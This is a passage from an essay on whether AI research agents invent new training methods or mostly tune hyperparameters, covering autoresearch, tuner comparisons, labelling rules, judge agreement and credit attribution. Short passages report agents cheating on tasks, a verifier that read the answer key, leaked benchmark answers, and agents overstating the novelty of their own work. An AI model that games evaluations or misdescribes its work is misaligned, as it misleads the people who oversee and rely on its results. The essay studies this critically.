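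Another commenter in that thread pointed to the last improvement in Karpathy's published chart, where the agent changed the random seed from 42 to 137. A seed only selects which random numbers a run uses. Unlike a better learning rate, a lucky seed has no value to anyone training another model, so an evaluator who cares only about usefulness still has to reject it. The same seed did not help when Karpathy's agent tried it in a later run.

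The dispute continued in *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*, a thread that hopechong (2026) started on 19 March. The user kraddypatties wrote that most of the trend "boils down to reinventing hyper-parameter tuning". Karpathy called this wrong and short-sighted, though he admitted that he had briefly considered the name "autotune". Another user, janalsncm, accepted that an agent could in theory invent techniques, but replied that Bayesian optimisation, a standard family of tuning methods, would in practice have found the vast majority of the actual changes much faster "if properly parameterized".

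The thread discussed an experiment by SkyPilot, which makes software for renting computing power. Its agent used 16 GPUs to run about 910 experiments in eight hours and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. SkyPilot reports that making the model wider mattered more than any single hyperparameter. But the script sets the width through the constant ASPECT_RATIO, one of the fourteen hyperparameters that Ferreira and colleagues extracted, so an ordinary tuner could have found that improvement too.

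When Karpathy was asked for changes a tuner could not have made, he cited a second round, which cut the nanochat record from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Its changes included a smear gate, which mixes some of the previous token's representation into the current one, and a backout connection, which lets the model subtract part of an earlier layer's output before predicting. "These are not just hyperparameters, they are new PyTorch code," he wrote.

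He is right about that, but he had told the agent to look for ideas in the modded-nanogpt project, where people were using both techniques in 2025 (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*). The agent had transferred working ideas from one codebase to another. METR (2026), which studies how much agents speed up AI research, considered agents' contributions to such speedruns relatively shallow as of April.

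### Agents with specialities

Ning and colleagues claimed more in their May 2026 study than Karpathy did for his default setup, since they described their recipes as "non-trivial" in the title. Every specialist ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could search the web and read the shared log. Humans made no decisions once a search had started.

| Task | Specialists | Trials | Starting result | Final result | Improvement |
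|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf (bits per byte, lower is better) | 10 | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 0.81% |
| 12-layer nanochat model (CORE, higher is better) | 5 | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 38.7% |
| Image classifier with at least 96% accuracy (seconds of training) | 5 | 97 | 26.36 | 25.15 | 4.59% |

Faster code and longer training largely explain the 38.7%. An agent specializing in systems noticed that the model's attention pattern forced most layers to use slow code. It switched every layer to a pattern with a fast implementation, and later agents used the time saved to train for longer, raising the target number of training tokens per weight from 12 to 130. The one new component in the final recipe, a small correction to the model's output scores, raised CORE from 0.2241 to 0.2244. When nanochat's maintainers trained a larger model seven times with identical code, CORE varied by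 0.016, so the component's contribution could easily be chance.

For the image classifier, the agents skipped accuracy checks used only for logging, shortened the training and raised the learning rate. One fast version just missed the accuracy requirement, and a quicker warm-up fixed this. Only the Parameter Golf recipe relies much on structural changes, such as a gate on the output of each attention head.

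Ning and colleagues call an edit "non-trivial" if it rewrites part of the program and a search over a fixed list of settings could not produce it. The edit need not be new to the field. They write that their agents "combine and transfer known techniques", and that nothing the agents proposed was as structurally novel as the original Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

To show that the agents did more than change numbers, they count the trials that came from an architecture specialist or are labeled as architecture in the log. These made up 157 of 1,197 trials (13.1%), including crashes and failures. They call this a strict lower bound on the share of non-numerical edits.

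The figure mostly reflects how the work was divided among specialists. Parameter Golf had ten specialists with roughly equal numbers of trials, and architecture accounts for 10.6% of its trials. The other two tasks had five specialists each, and architecture accounts for about 21%. An architecture specialist could also submit a purely numerical change, since the instructions allowed adding or removing a layer. The examples of rewritten code are better evidence that the agents went beyond tuning, but they don't show how often this happened.

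The control experiments are more informative, though each arrangement had only a single run of 200 trials on Parameter Golf. With specialists and a shared log, the agents improved the record 16 times and reached 1.0731. Without the log, they improved it three times and reached 1.0774, and 61.5% of their trials exceeded the time allowed for evaluation, compared with 19% with the log. Claude Opus 4.7 evidently made good use of past results. But Ning and colleagues did not test a conventional tuning program as a control, so it is unclear how much of each gain such a program would have found.

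### The cheap alternative

If an agent's work is mostly tuning, it should be compared with a program built for tuning. Such programs have existed for decades, and they use almost no compute to choose the next trial. Supporters of the usefulness view have little reason to reject this comparison, because they hold that only the result and its cost matter. By that standard, an agent that matches a cheap tuning program has added little, however impressive its code.

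Ferreira and colleagues made the comparison on autoresearch in March 2026. Two of their classical methods represent different ways of searching.

CMA-ES treats a set of hyperparameters as a point in space and draws new points from a bell-shaped cloud,

x ~ N(μ, σ²C)

where μ is the centre of the cloud, σ its overall size and C a matrix that describes its shape. After scoring some points, it moves the centre towards the better ones and stretches the cloud in the directions that brought improvement. If a higher learning rate helps only together with a larger batch, the cloud gradually tilts to follow that combination.

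TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides past trials into a good group and the rest. It estimates how common each setting is in the good group, l(x), and in the rest, g(x). It next tries a point where l(x)/g(x) is high, meaning that its settings are frequent among the good trials and rare among the others.

Both methods searched the fourteen extracted hyperparameters, within ranges the researchers chose by hand. One agent could only set values for the same fourteen, while another could rewrite the training file freely. Every method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and the researchers ran each three times. They did not count the language models' inference time, which favours the agents.

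| Method | What it could change | Average best score (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC (predicts scores with decision trees) | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 36% |
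| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any code | 0.9826 | 3% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

Within the fixed space, the classical methods won easily. The agent restricted to fourteen settings barely improved on the original 0.991 and did worse than random search. It rarely ran out of memory because its steps were only about a seventh as large as TPE's. Two other methods that rely on a language model ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, even though the model was shown every earlier failure. The researchers tested the fourteen-setting agent only with the small Qwen models, so a stronger model might do better.

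The agent did much better when it could edit the code freely. It achieved about two thirds of TPE's improvement over the original script with Qwen3.5-27B, and nearly all of it with Claude Opus 4.6. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that free editing narrows the gap without closing it. That is too strong for Opus, which is tied with TPE on this evidence, because the remaining difference is 0.0002 while the standard deviations over the three runs are 0.0019 for TPE and 0.0027 for the agent.

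In Centaur, the researchers' hybrid of the approaches, CMA-ES proposes every trial. In about 30% of trials, a language model receives the proposal, the values of μ, σ and C, and some earlier results. It can replace the proposal with its own, and nearly always does. CMA-ES then learns from the outcome of every trial, including those the language model changed.

In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 sequences and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose short-range attention, which saves memory. These changes produced a new best score for that run. They relied on knowledge about neural networks that a tuner cannot get from the scores alone.

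With Opus, Centaur beat TPE by 0.0029, the clearest lead in the table. Ferreira and colleagues also report that a model with only 0.8 billion weights was enough for Centaur to beat all the classical methods, but that version's score of 0.9766 is as close to TPE's as the Opus agent's is. Centaur's score worsened to 0.9902 when Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the trials instead of 30%.

### What the comparison says about algorithmic ability

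Janalsncm's claim is fairly well supported when applied to tuning. On this script, a standard tuner matched the best code-editing agent without writing any code, and it reached the Qwen agent's level about four times as fast. A laboratory that wants better values for known settings should probably start with TPE or a hybrid.

The comparison is a much weaker test of whether agents can devise learning methods. Ferreira and colleagues do not sort their agents' edits by kind, so the Opus agent's 0.9770 could come from good settings, new code or both. They tested one small model that trains for five minutes, on a script that an expert had already refined, so a useful new method might have had little room to improve the result. Their agents also had no access to papers or other tools, unlike the agents in Ning and colleagues' study.

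The tuner also depends on someone else to list the settings it can tune. TPE could not have added the missing multiplier to nanochat's attention, because the code had no constant for it. Once the agent had added one, TPE could have tuned it. The phrase "if properly parameterized" therefore leaves out the work of deciding what to parameterize, which may need real understanding and is where an agent has an advantage.

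One way to separate the two abilities would be to run TPE on both the original script and the code an agent submits, with the same budget and with any new constants added to the list of settings to tune. If the agent's version still performed better, better values for the old settings would probably not explain the lead. If the lead disappeared, the agent would have done the same work as a tuner for more money, which would count against it even for someone who does not care what kind of change it made. The same would be true in Si and colleagues' January study, where the best GRPO result was a tuning idea.

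## Where the line falls and whether judges agree on it

Si and colleagues classified the best GRPO result as a tuning idea, but it would have counted as an algorithmic idea under a different rule. A share such as "46% algorithmic" therefore depends on the rule and on who applies it, because two careful readers can classify the same patch differently.

### The invented patch under three rules

The table applies three rules to the five edits in the invented patch. The first, from Chi and colleagues, depends on whether an edit changes how the model learns. The second, from Si and colleagues, depends on whether the edit needs anything beyond the settings that the original code offers. The third, the distance view, depends on whether the edit introduces an option that no published method uses. Applying the second and third rules to single edits simplifies them, because Si and colleagues classify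 whole ideas and Yang and colleagues measure whole methods.

| Edit in the invented patch | Lines changed | Changes how the model learns | Needs new code | Absent from published methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 1 | No | No | No |
| Memory fix and larger batch | 14 | No | Yes | No |
| Different optimizer | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Added loss term | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unfamiliar normalisation step | 9 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
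| Algorithmic share of edits | | 40% or 60% | 80% | 0% or 20% |
| Algorithmic share of lines | | 17% or 48% | 97% | 0% or 31% |

The same five edits are anywhere from 0% to 80% algorithmic.

The normalisation step looks more like research than any other change in the patch does, but it fits none of Chi and colleagues' eight families because they don't cover architecture. The nearest family, trainable capacity, is on the run side, and the step adds no trainable weights. A judge who considers architecture part of the learning method would still count the step and get 60%.

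The memory fix causes the opposite problem. No setting in the script could have released the table of intermediate results, so the agent had to write code. Si and colleagues' rule has only two categories and, read literally, classifies the fix as algorithmic. A sensible judge might disagree, but would then be applying an unwritten rule.

Under the distance rule, everything depends on whether someone has already published the normalisation step. The engineer who reads the patch doesn't know.

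### Why the same edit gets different labels

The best GRPO result counts as tuning because the original code already offered the simpler loss. In the patches that Si and colleagues published, the agents select it by changing one setting, loss_type, from grpo_clip to reinforce_with_baseline.

If the starting code had not included this option, Sonnet would have needed a few lines of new code to implement the same mathematics, and its 69.4% result would have counted as algorithmic. Si and colleagues name Sonnet as the exception to their conclusion about algorithmic ideas, but on the GRPO task it is an exception only because the starting code included the option.

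The same switch also appears in ideas that need new code. In one of them, which reached 65.6%, Sonnet gave correct answers a slightly higher reward if they contained more reasoning steps. The patch also switched the loss and raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003. The rule counts the whole patch as algorithmic because of the reward change, although another of Sonnet's ideas reached 69.4% by changing only settings.

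Changing a loss weight can count as both a hyperparameter change and a change to the loss, even within one set of definitions. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave four agents eight GPUs and 12 hours to improve published models on 25 scientific tasks. On a task about power flow in electricity grids, Claude Opus 4.6 cut the error by 64.4% with a new loss term, a new learning-rate schedule, and an increase in the weight of an existing loss term from 0.1 to 0.3. Chi and colleagues define a hyperparameter as a number the algorithm takes as given, and this weight fits that definition. But they also define a change to the loss as adding, removing or reweighting a term, so the edit falls on both sides of their line.

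Schedules, which change a setting during training, are a similar case. Chi and colleagues' introduction lists them under algorithmic design, but none of the eight families mentions them, so a judge could easily file a schedule under hyperparameters or training length. Sonnet's best nanoGPT idea in Si and colleagues' study consists largely of schedules. For instance, it lowers the weight decay from 0.1170 to 0.0210 when training is 59.65% complete, and holds the learning rate steady for the first 30.45%. The original code had a single fixed weight decay, so the idea needs new code. Yet one would expect constants like 59.65% from a tuning program. Si and colleagues give 3.208 as Sonnet's best loss in both categories, so we can't tell from their results which label this idea received.

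The organisers of AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, also had to decide what entrants could change. According to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), an entrant may write only five functions, which cover the update rule, the optimizer's starting state (including any schedule), the choice of data for each batch, the batch size, and preparation for evaluation. The organisers fix the model and the data pipeline. Schedules and data selection therefore count as part of the training algorithm but architecture does not, so Muon would be a legitimate entry and the unfamiliar normalisation step would not.

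AlgoPerf also treats instructions for tuning as part of a method. Under one of the rule sets in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), an entrant whose algorithm has hyperparameters must also submit the ranges to search. This is reasonable, since nobody can run an optimizer without choosing a learning rate, but it leaves no clean separation between the algorithm and its settings. The organisers expected that even detailed rules would not cover every case, so they prohibited some kinds of submission in general terms and left rulings on individual entries to a "spirit [of the rules] jury".

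Data is easier to deal with because the data family has only 21 of the 263 submissions, so moving it would have a limited effect. If Chi and colleagues had put it on the run side, between 101 and 122 submissions (38% to 46%) would still count as changing how the model learns.

Adapters cannot be classified from the numbers in the same way. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a programmer attaches to a model and trains while the original weights stay fixed. Chi and colleagues put its size and placement on the run side, but the placement determines which parts of the model can change, and many people would call that architecture. Under Si and colleagues' rule, resizing an adapter through an existing setting is tuning, while attaching one to a layer that the code does not support is algorithmic.

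In one of Chi and colleagues' tasks, there is almost no distinction between an algorithmic advance and engineering tuning. The repository averages 72 image classifiers with equal weights. One agent built a test program that scored a set of weights in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then compared several ways of choosing the weights. Equal weights gave an accuracy of 0.6880 on the agent's own test. Adding classifiers one at a time, only if they helped, gave 0.7025, and learning all 72 weights by gradient descent gave 0.7020.

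Chi and colleagues discuss the submission with the 72 weights among those that changed how the model learns. That seems right, because the agent replaced the procedure for choosing the weights and did not just pick new values. It found them by minimising a loss, which is also how a neural network learns. Still, a judge who applied their definition of a hyperparameter literally could defend calling this tuning, because the weights are numbers that the averaging step takes as given.

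### What to count

Even with an agreed rule, the algorithmic share depends on whether one counts submissions or labels. Chi and colleagues count submissions, and 122 of 263 (46%) change how the model learns. But a submission matches 3.13 families on average, so the classifier assigned about 263 × 3.13 = 823 labels. Changes to the loss, the supervision and the data account for 87 + 66 + 21 = 174 of these. New update rules can add at most 122, one for each submission that changes how the model learns. The algorithmic share of labels is therefore between 174/823 and 296/823, or 21% to 36%.

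The algorithmic share of labels is lower because almost every submission also changes the length of training or how often the program saves the model. These changes form a family with 253 labels, and without it the algorithmic share would be between 31% and 52%. The family could reasonably be left out, since at least one task's instructions call for a long run. Leaving it out affects the result about as much as some differences between models.

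Counting lines of code instead of edits changes the result again. In the invented patch, the share of lines under the new-code rule is 97%, mostly because the memory fix and the normalisation step are long. The share of edits also depends on how a judge divides the patch. If a judge splits "memory fix and larger batch" into two edits, the share under Chi and colleagues' families falls from 40% to 33%, even though the code is the same.

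An evaluator could also score a patch by counting only the edits that helped. In case A from the first section, the higher learning rate and the larger batch helped, but neither changes how the model learns. In case B, the larger batch, the loss term and the normalisation step helped, so one third of the helpful edits change how the model learns, or two thirds if architecture counts.

Zhong and colleagues also let a run have more than one label. Hyperparameter tuning appears in 56% of Claude Opus's runs and architecture changes in 44%. For Codex, tuning appears in 44% of runs, and feature engineering, data augmentation and loss design in 24% each. Those four already add up to 116%, so loss design makes up at most 24/116, or 21%, of Codex's labels. The 24% is a share of runs, so it is the better figure to compare with Chi and colleagues' 33% of submissions that change the loss, although the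 tasks are entirely different.

### Agreement by luck

Two judges who apply the same rule to the same unit can still disagree. The percentage of patches they label the same way is a misleading measure of agreement if one label is rare. Suppose two judges separately read the same 100 patches and decide whether each one contains a novel method.

| | Judge 2: novel | Judge 2: not novel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
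| Judge 1: novel | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Judge 1: not novel | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 80 patches, which sounds respectable. But two judges who each labelled 15% of the patches novel at random would agree on

p_e = 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745

or about 75 of the 100. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this luck, is

κ = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22

The low kappa reflects a real problem, since judge 2 accepts only five of the 15 patches that judge 1 calls novel. If both labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

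Both judges would also report the same share of novel work, 15%. Two studies that report similar shares therefore don't confirm each other unless they also classify the same patches as novel.

Kappa cannot be calculated when all judges give every item the same label, because p_o and p_e are then both 1 and kappa is 0/0. This was the case when Zhong and colleagues had auditing agents from several companies check the same runs for cheating, and none of them flagged a run. Their agreement does not show that they could recognise cheating. Better evidence comes from a pilot study in which agents had cheated on 5 of 12 tasks and auditors from three model families flagged every known case.

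Most labels of algorithmic work have not been tested this way. Neither Chi and colleagues nor Si and colleagues report how often their language-model judge agrees with a human expert. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* and Zou and colleagues each used a single human labeller. No study in this literature seems to report how often several experts agree when they label the same patches independently. Without that figure, nobody knows how well a language model could do, since it can't be expected to match experts who disagree with each other.

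### Small errors and rare inventions

A judge can label nearly every patch correctly and still badly misestimate the share that are novel. Its accuracy has two measures, sensitivity (the fraction of truly novel patches it calls novel) and specificity (the fraction of ordinary patches it calls ordinary).

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 10 of 1,000 patches are truly novel. On average, the judge identifies 9 of the 10 but also mislabels 5% of the 990 ordinary patches, which is 49.5. It therefore reports 58.5 novel patches, or 5.9% instead of 1%, and about five in six of those are ordinary.

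In general, if p is the true share, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the observed share is

q = s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With the numbers above, p = (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01, as it should be.

The correction works only if someone has measured s and c precisely. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 96% when it is really 95%, the corrected share is 2.2% instead of 1%. If the evaluator assumes 94%, the corrected share is slightly negative. Experts would have to label about 475 ordinary patches to estimate a specificity near 95% with a standard error of one percentage point, since √(0.95 × 0.05 / 475) = 0.01.

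Judge errors distort the measured share of common labels much less than that of rare ones. If the judge behind Chi and colleagues' 46% had the same error rates, the corrected share would be 49%. An unvalidated judge may therefore be tolerable for determining whether agents change the learning method at all, but it is close to useless for measuring how often they invent something.

People can reduce the problem by checking every patch that the judge calls novel, as Li and colleagues did before reporting 1.2%. This removes false alarms but doesn't recover novel solutions that the judge missed. If their judge found 90% of the novel solutions, the true share would be about 1.3%, and if it found half, the share would be 2.4%. They told the judge to choose an ordinary category when in doubt, which makes misses more likely.

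The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same errors with every agent. That is doubtful if some agents describe ordinary work in more impressive language than others.

### Agents' descriptions of their own work

In October 2026 Zhong and colleagues reported that agents' judgements of novelty differed systematically from those of people. Their example is the cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave,

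η(t) = ½ · η_max · (1 + cos(πt/T))

where η_max is the highest learning rate, t the current step and T the total number of steps. Programmers have used this schedule for years. Claude Code nevertheless treated it as a creative breakthrough in several runs. Zhong and colleagues don't say how often this happened, so it is evidence that agents make this mistake but not of how common it is.

The researchers tried to correct the tendency with extra instructions. The agent had to search the literature before planning, and once an hour it had to answer questions such as whether it was designing creative experiments or just adjusting hyperparameters. Claude Opus's average improvement over the published models rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. On the power-grid task, Opus reorganised the training around the physical laws that govern the currents. The scores don't show whether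 the agents also became better at recognising old ideas.

An agent's description of its work can mislead both the agent and a judge. The program used by He and colleagues sorts edits by keywords in the agent's one-sentence summary, and Li and colleagues gave their judge the agent's journal along with the code.

In Si and colleagues' study, Sonnet's descriptions of two of its ideas differ widely from the code. Sonnet described one as a simulation of mathematical working memory. The code uses text pattern matching to extract formulas from earlier correct answers and adds up to eight of them to later prompts. The patch also switches the loss and raises the learning rate.

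The other idea is to train the model on mathematically equivalent versions of the same problem, for instance with different variable names. To rename the variable n, the code replaces every letter n in the problem with m, so "Find the number" becomes "Fimd the mumber". A judge would have to read the code to see that it mainly adds spelling mistakes, because the description alone sounds like a plausible method for making a model more robust.

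### Reviewers that run the code

Reading the code helps judges, and running it may help more. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study that compares reviewers working from text with reviewers working from code. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, led the study, which appeared in November 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote papers, posted them to a shared server and reviewed each other's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion weights, small enough for other agents to check the results.

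One laboratory founded a journal with agents as referees. Working from the text alone, they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions mentioned the limitation. Their sensitivity was therefore 69% and their specificity only 38%. This makes the denominator of the correction formula above 0.6875 + 0.375 − 1, or about 0.06, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed share by about 16. The sample is small, and the referees were looking for flaws rather than novelty, but a judge this weak provides almost no information about which drafts are sound.

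A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' ranking was therefore informative, since major criticisms were more than twice as likely to overturn the conclusion, but the editor had to run the scripts to find out which ones did.

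Reading the code worked better than reading the paper. When the referees were unavailable, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

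Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement between people, because many of the agents ran on the same few model families and had the same blind spots. Two copies of a model could reach a kappa near 1 by making the same mistakes. Maier also reports that all 21 text-only judges in one test failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled.

Running code can show whether a method does what its author claims, but not whether it is new. To compare novelty, the researchers had two Gemini models rate 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, without telling the models who had written them. The models rated the human papers 0.39 points higher for novelty and the agent papers about two points higher for experimental rigour. Text-only judges did badly elsewhere in the study, so the small gap in novelty scores is weak evidence about how novel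 the agents' papers are.

The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers from major conferences, all on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

| | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
| Proposes a fix that beats the strongest baseline | 76% | 11% |

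The differences are too large to dismiss, but they reflect more than inventiveness. Conference reviewers had already selected the human papers, partly for novelty, whereas the agents could post whatever they wrote. Negative results earned as much credit as positive ones in the agents' community, so the agents had less reason to look for a winning method. The 20% also counts new benchmarks and newly observed phenomena, so it does not measure the share of algorithmic advances. The 11% is closer to that share, although a fix that beats the baseline may still be a known technique.

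The agents were better at checking numbers than at interpreting them. Before publishing, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents openly corrected an earlier claim. Yet of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect, and the agents' journal found overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. An agent's measurements may therefore deserve more trust than its claims about what it discovered.

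### A shared set of labelled patches

Disagreements about schedules or loss weights come from the rules, so better judges would not resolve them. If several experts labelled the same set of patches and published how much they agreed, the results would show how much of the disagreement comes from the rules and how much from the judges. Chi and colleagues have released every scored submission, and Si and colleagues have released their agents' ideas and code, so the material for such a set already exists.

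For each edit, the experts would record which part of the training procedure it changes, whether the original settings could have produced it, and whether they know a published method that does the same thing. They would work independently, without seeing the score or the agent's description. Other researchers could use these labels to calculate the share under any rule and unit they preferred, and to measure a language model's sensitivity and specificity before using it on thousands of patches.

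About 500 patches would be enough to estimate specificity to within a percentage point or so. If the true share of novel patches is 1%, a random sample of that size would contain only about five, so the organisers would have to add more patches that are likely to be novel to measure sensitivity. At 15 minutes a patch, three experts would need 375 hours in total, which is reasonable for a field that uses twelve hours of GPU time to score a single submission.

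The experts might agree closely on which part of the code a patch changes but often disagree on whether its idea is new. Evaluators could then treat the share of work in each part of the code as a measurement, but they would have to report the share of novel work as a range that covers the experts' different answers.

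## Whether the algorithmic change caused the gain

Even if experts agreed on every label, the labels would only describe what an agent changed, not what caused the gain. A patch can contain a real change to the learning method even though its whole gain comes from a higher learning rate. Submissions that change how the model learns score higher on average in AI4AI-Bench, but stronger agents wrote more of them, so the averages don't show that those changes caused the higher scores. To find the cause of a gain, an experimenter has to train versions of the code that the agent never submitted, and the answer depends on which versions they compare.

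### Dividing the credit

Suppose an agent submits a patch that changes some hyperparameters and adds a new term to the training loss. An evaluator trains four versions and measures how much each one lowers the loss on unseen text. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Original code | 0.00 |
| New settings only | 0.05 |
| New loss term only | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.10 |

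The separate reductions add up to 0.06, so the remaining 0.04 appears only when both changes are present. For example, the new term may keep training steady enough for the model to benefit from a higher learning rate.

Adding the term to the original code lowers the loss by 0.01, which is 10% of the total gain. Removing the term from the finished patch (an ablation) reduces the gain from 0.10 to 0.05, so the term seems to account for 50%. Both measurements are correct. They differ because only the ablation credits the term with the 0.04 gain that requires both the term and the rest of the patch.

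The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a group of players, is a compromise between the two. It averages a change's contribution over every order in which someone could add the changes:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of changes that come before change i in a given order, and v(S) is the gain from making only those changes. The new term contributes 0.01 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.03, or 30% of the gain. The new settings account for the other 70%.

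Shapley values always add up to the total gain, but ablation results often don't. Removing the settings from the patch would reduce the gain by 0.09, so ablation would attribute 90% of the gain to the settings and 50% to the term. However, the equal split of the shared 0.04 in the Shapley calculation is a convention and doesn't describe how training works. A laboratory that already uses the new settings should expect a gain of 0.05 from the term, and one that keeps the old settings should expect 0.01. The term's Shapley share of 30% is most useful as a summary for readers with no particular use in mind.

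All three percentages depend on settings the agent chose while the new term was in the code, and those settings may not suit the old method. If the evaluator searches for settings that suit the original code and finds some that lower its loss by 0.08, the patch is only 0.02 better than the retuned original, and the new term's share of the gain falls to 20%.

This comparison uses a retuned baseline, which is the old method given as much tuning as the new one received. The evaluator should also tune the patched version, or the old method may get an unfair advantage.

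### The cost in training runs

The table shows how many runs each test needs for a patch with five or ten changes. The count for the retuned baseline is based on an assumed 100 tuning trials each for the old and new code.

| Test | Runs needed | 5 changes | 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, one change at a time | n + 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 32 | 1,024 |
| Retuned baseline | 2 × 100 | 200 | 200 |
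| Shapley values with every version retuned | 2ⁿ × 100 | 3,200 | 102,400 |

For five changes, the last row takes 11 days on one GPU if a run lasts five minutes. At AI4AI-Bench's limit of twelve hours per run, it takes more than four years.

An evaluator can reduce the number of runs by estimating Shapley values from a random sample of orders. With ten changes, each order needs at most nine new runs, so 20 orders need about 180 runs instead of 1,024. The evaluator can also treat all the changed settings as one change and all the changes to the learning method as another. This leaves only four versions to run, as in the invented example, and directly tests whether tuning or the new method produced the gain.

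### The best of twenty useless changes

Because scores vary between runs of the same code, an agent that tries many changes will sometimes be lucky.

Suppose an agent makes 20 changes that have no effect, and the scores vary between runs in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of the 20 will, on average, look 1.87σ better than the true mean. A rough check is to find the value z that all 20 runs have an even chance of staying below. If Φ(z) is the probability that one run stays below z,

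Φ(z)²⁰ = 0.5, so Φ(z) = 0.966 and z = 1.82

The average best result is slightly higher than this median, at about 2.5σ for 100 useless changes. An agent that keeps whatever scores best will therefore report gains even if none of its ideas work.

The remedy is to rerun the chosen version with new random seeds. The earlier luck doesn't carry over, so a useless change falls back to the average. The evaluator has to fix the number of new runs in advance and count all of them, because otherwise the agent could rerun the experiment until it got a good result, which would select for luck again.

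The evaluator usually needs several runs of each version. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between runs. A gain of one σ is twice its standard error with eight runs of each version, and a gain of half a σ requires 32 runs of each to reach the same ratio. Late in a search, when improvements are small, checking an improvement can take more compute than finding it.

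Using the same seed for every run does not remove the noise. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) found almost as much variation between runs with identical seeds as between runs with different ones. A GPU can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly, and these small differences grow during training.

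They also retrained their best models with new seeds. The original results were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns, a smaller gap than one would expect from picking the best of hundreds of equally good candidates. This is probably because most settings in their search were clearly bad, so only a few candidates could win by luck. Selection inflates the best result more when the candidates hardly differ, as when an agent makes small edits to a well-tuned script.

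### How old methods caught up

Melis and colleagues studied research done by humans. By 2017, several new network designs had beaten the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward. Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM and two of its successors with the same automatic program. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, for models with 24 to 28 million weights.

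| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated architecture search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

After tuning, the LSTM went from last place to first. It improved by 10.7 points and the highway network by only 3.2, probably because its inventors had already tuned the highway network carefully. Researchers naturally spend more effort on their own method than on the one they hope to beat, and an agent also gives its own method more tuning if it adjusts settings only after adding its new idea.

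The comparison took a lot of compute, since the tuner ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM with six or seven settings. The result is unlikely to be specific to one training recipe, though, because *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) reports 57.3 for a plain LSTM with a different optimizer.

Image generation has a similar history. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven versions on four datasets in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017). They tried 100 random settings for each version, then retrained it 50 times at its best setting with new seeds. They concluded that most versions could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper. A poor method could beat a good one if it got much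 more tuning.

However, their table shows that one newer version, WGAN, has a better average than the original on all four datasets, although its lead on handwritten digits is negligible. On photographs of faces, another version scores 30.0 to the original's 55.0 (lower is better). So tuning explained much of the apparent progress, but some of the new methods helped on some data.

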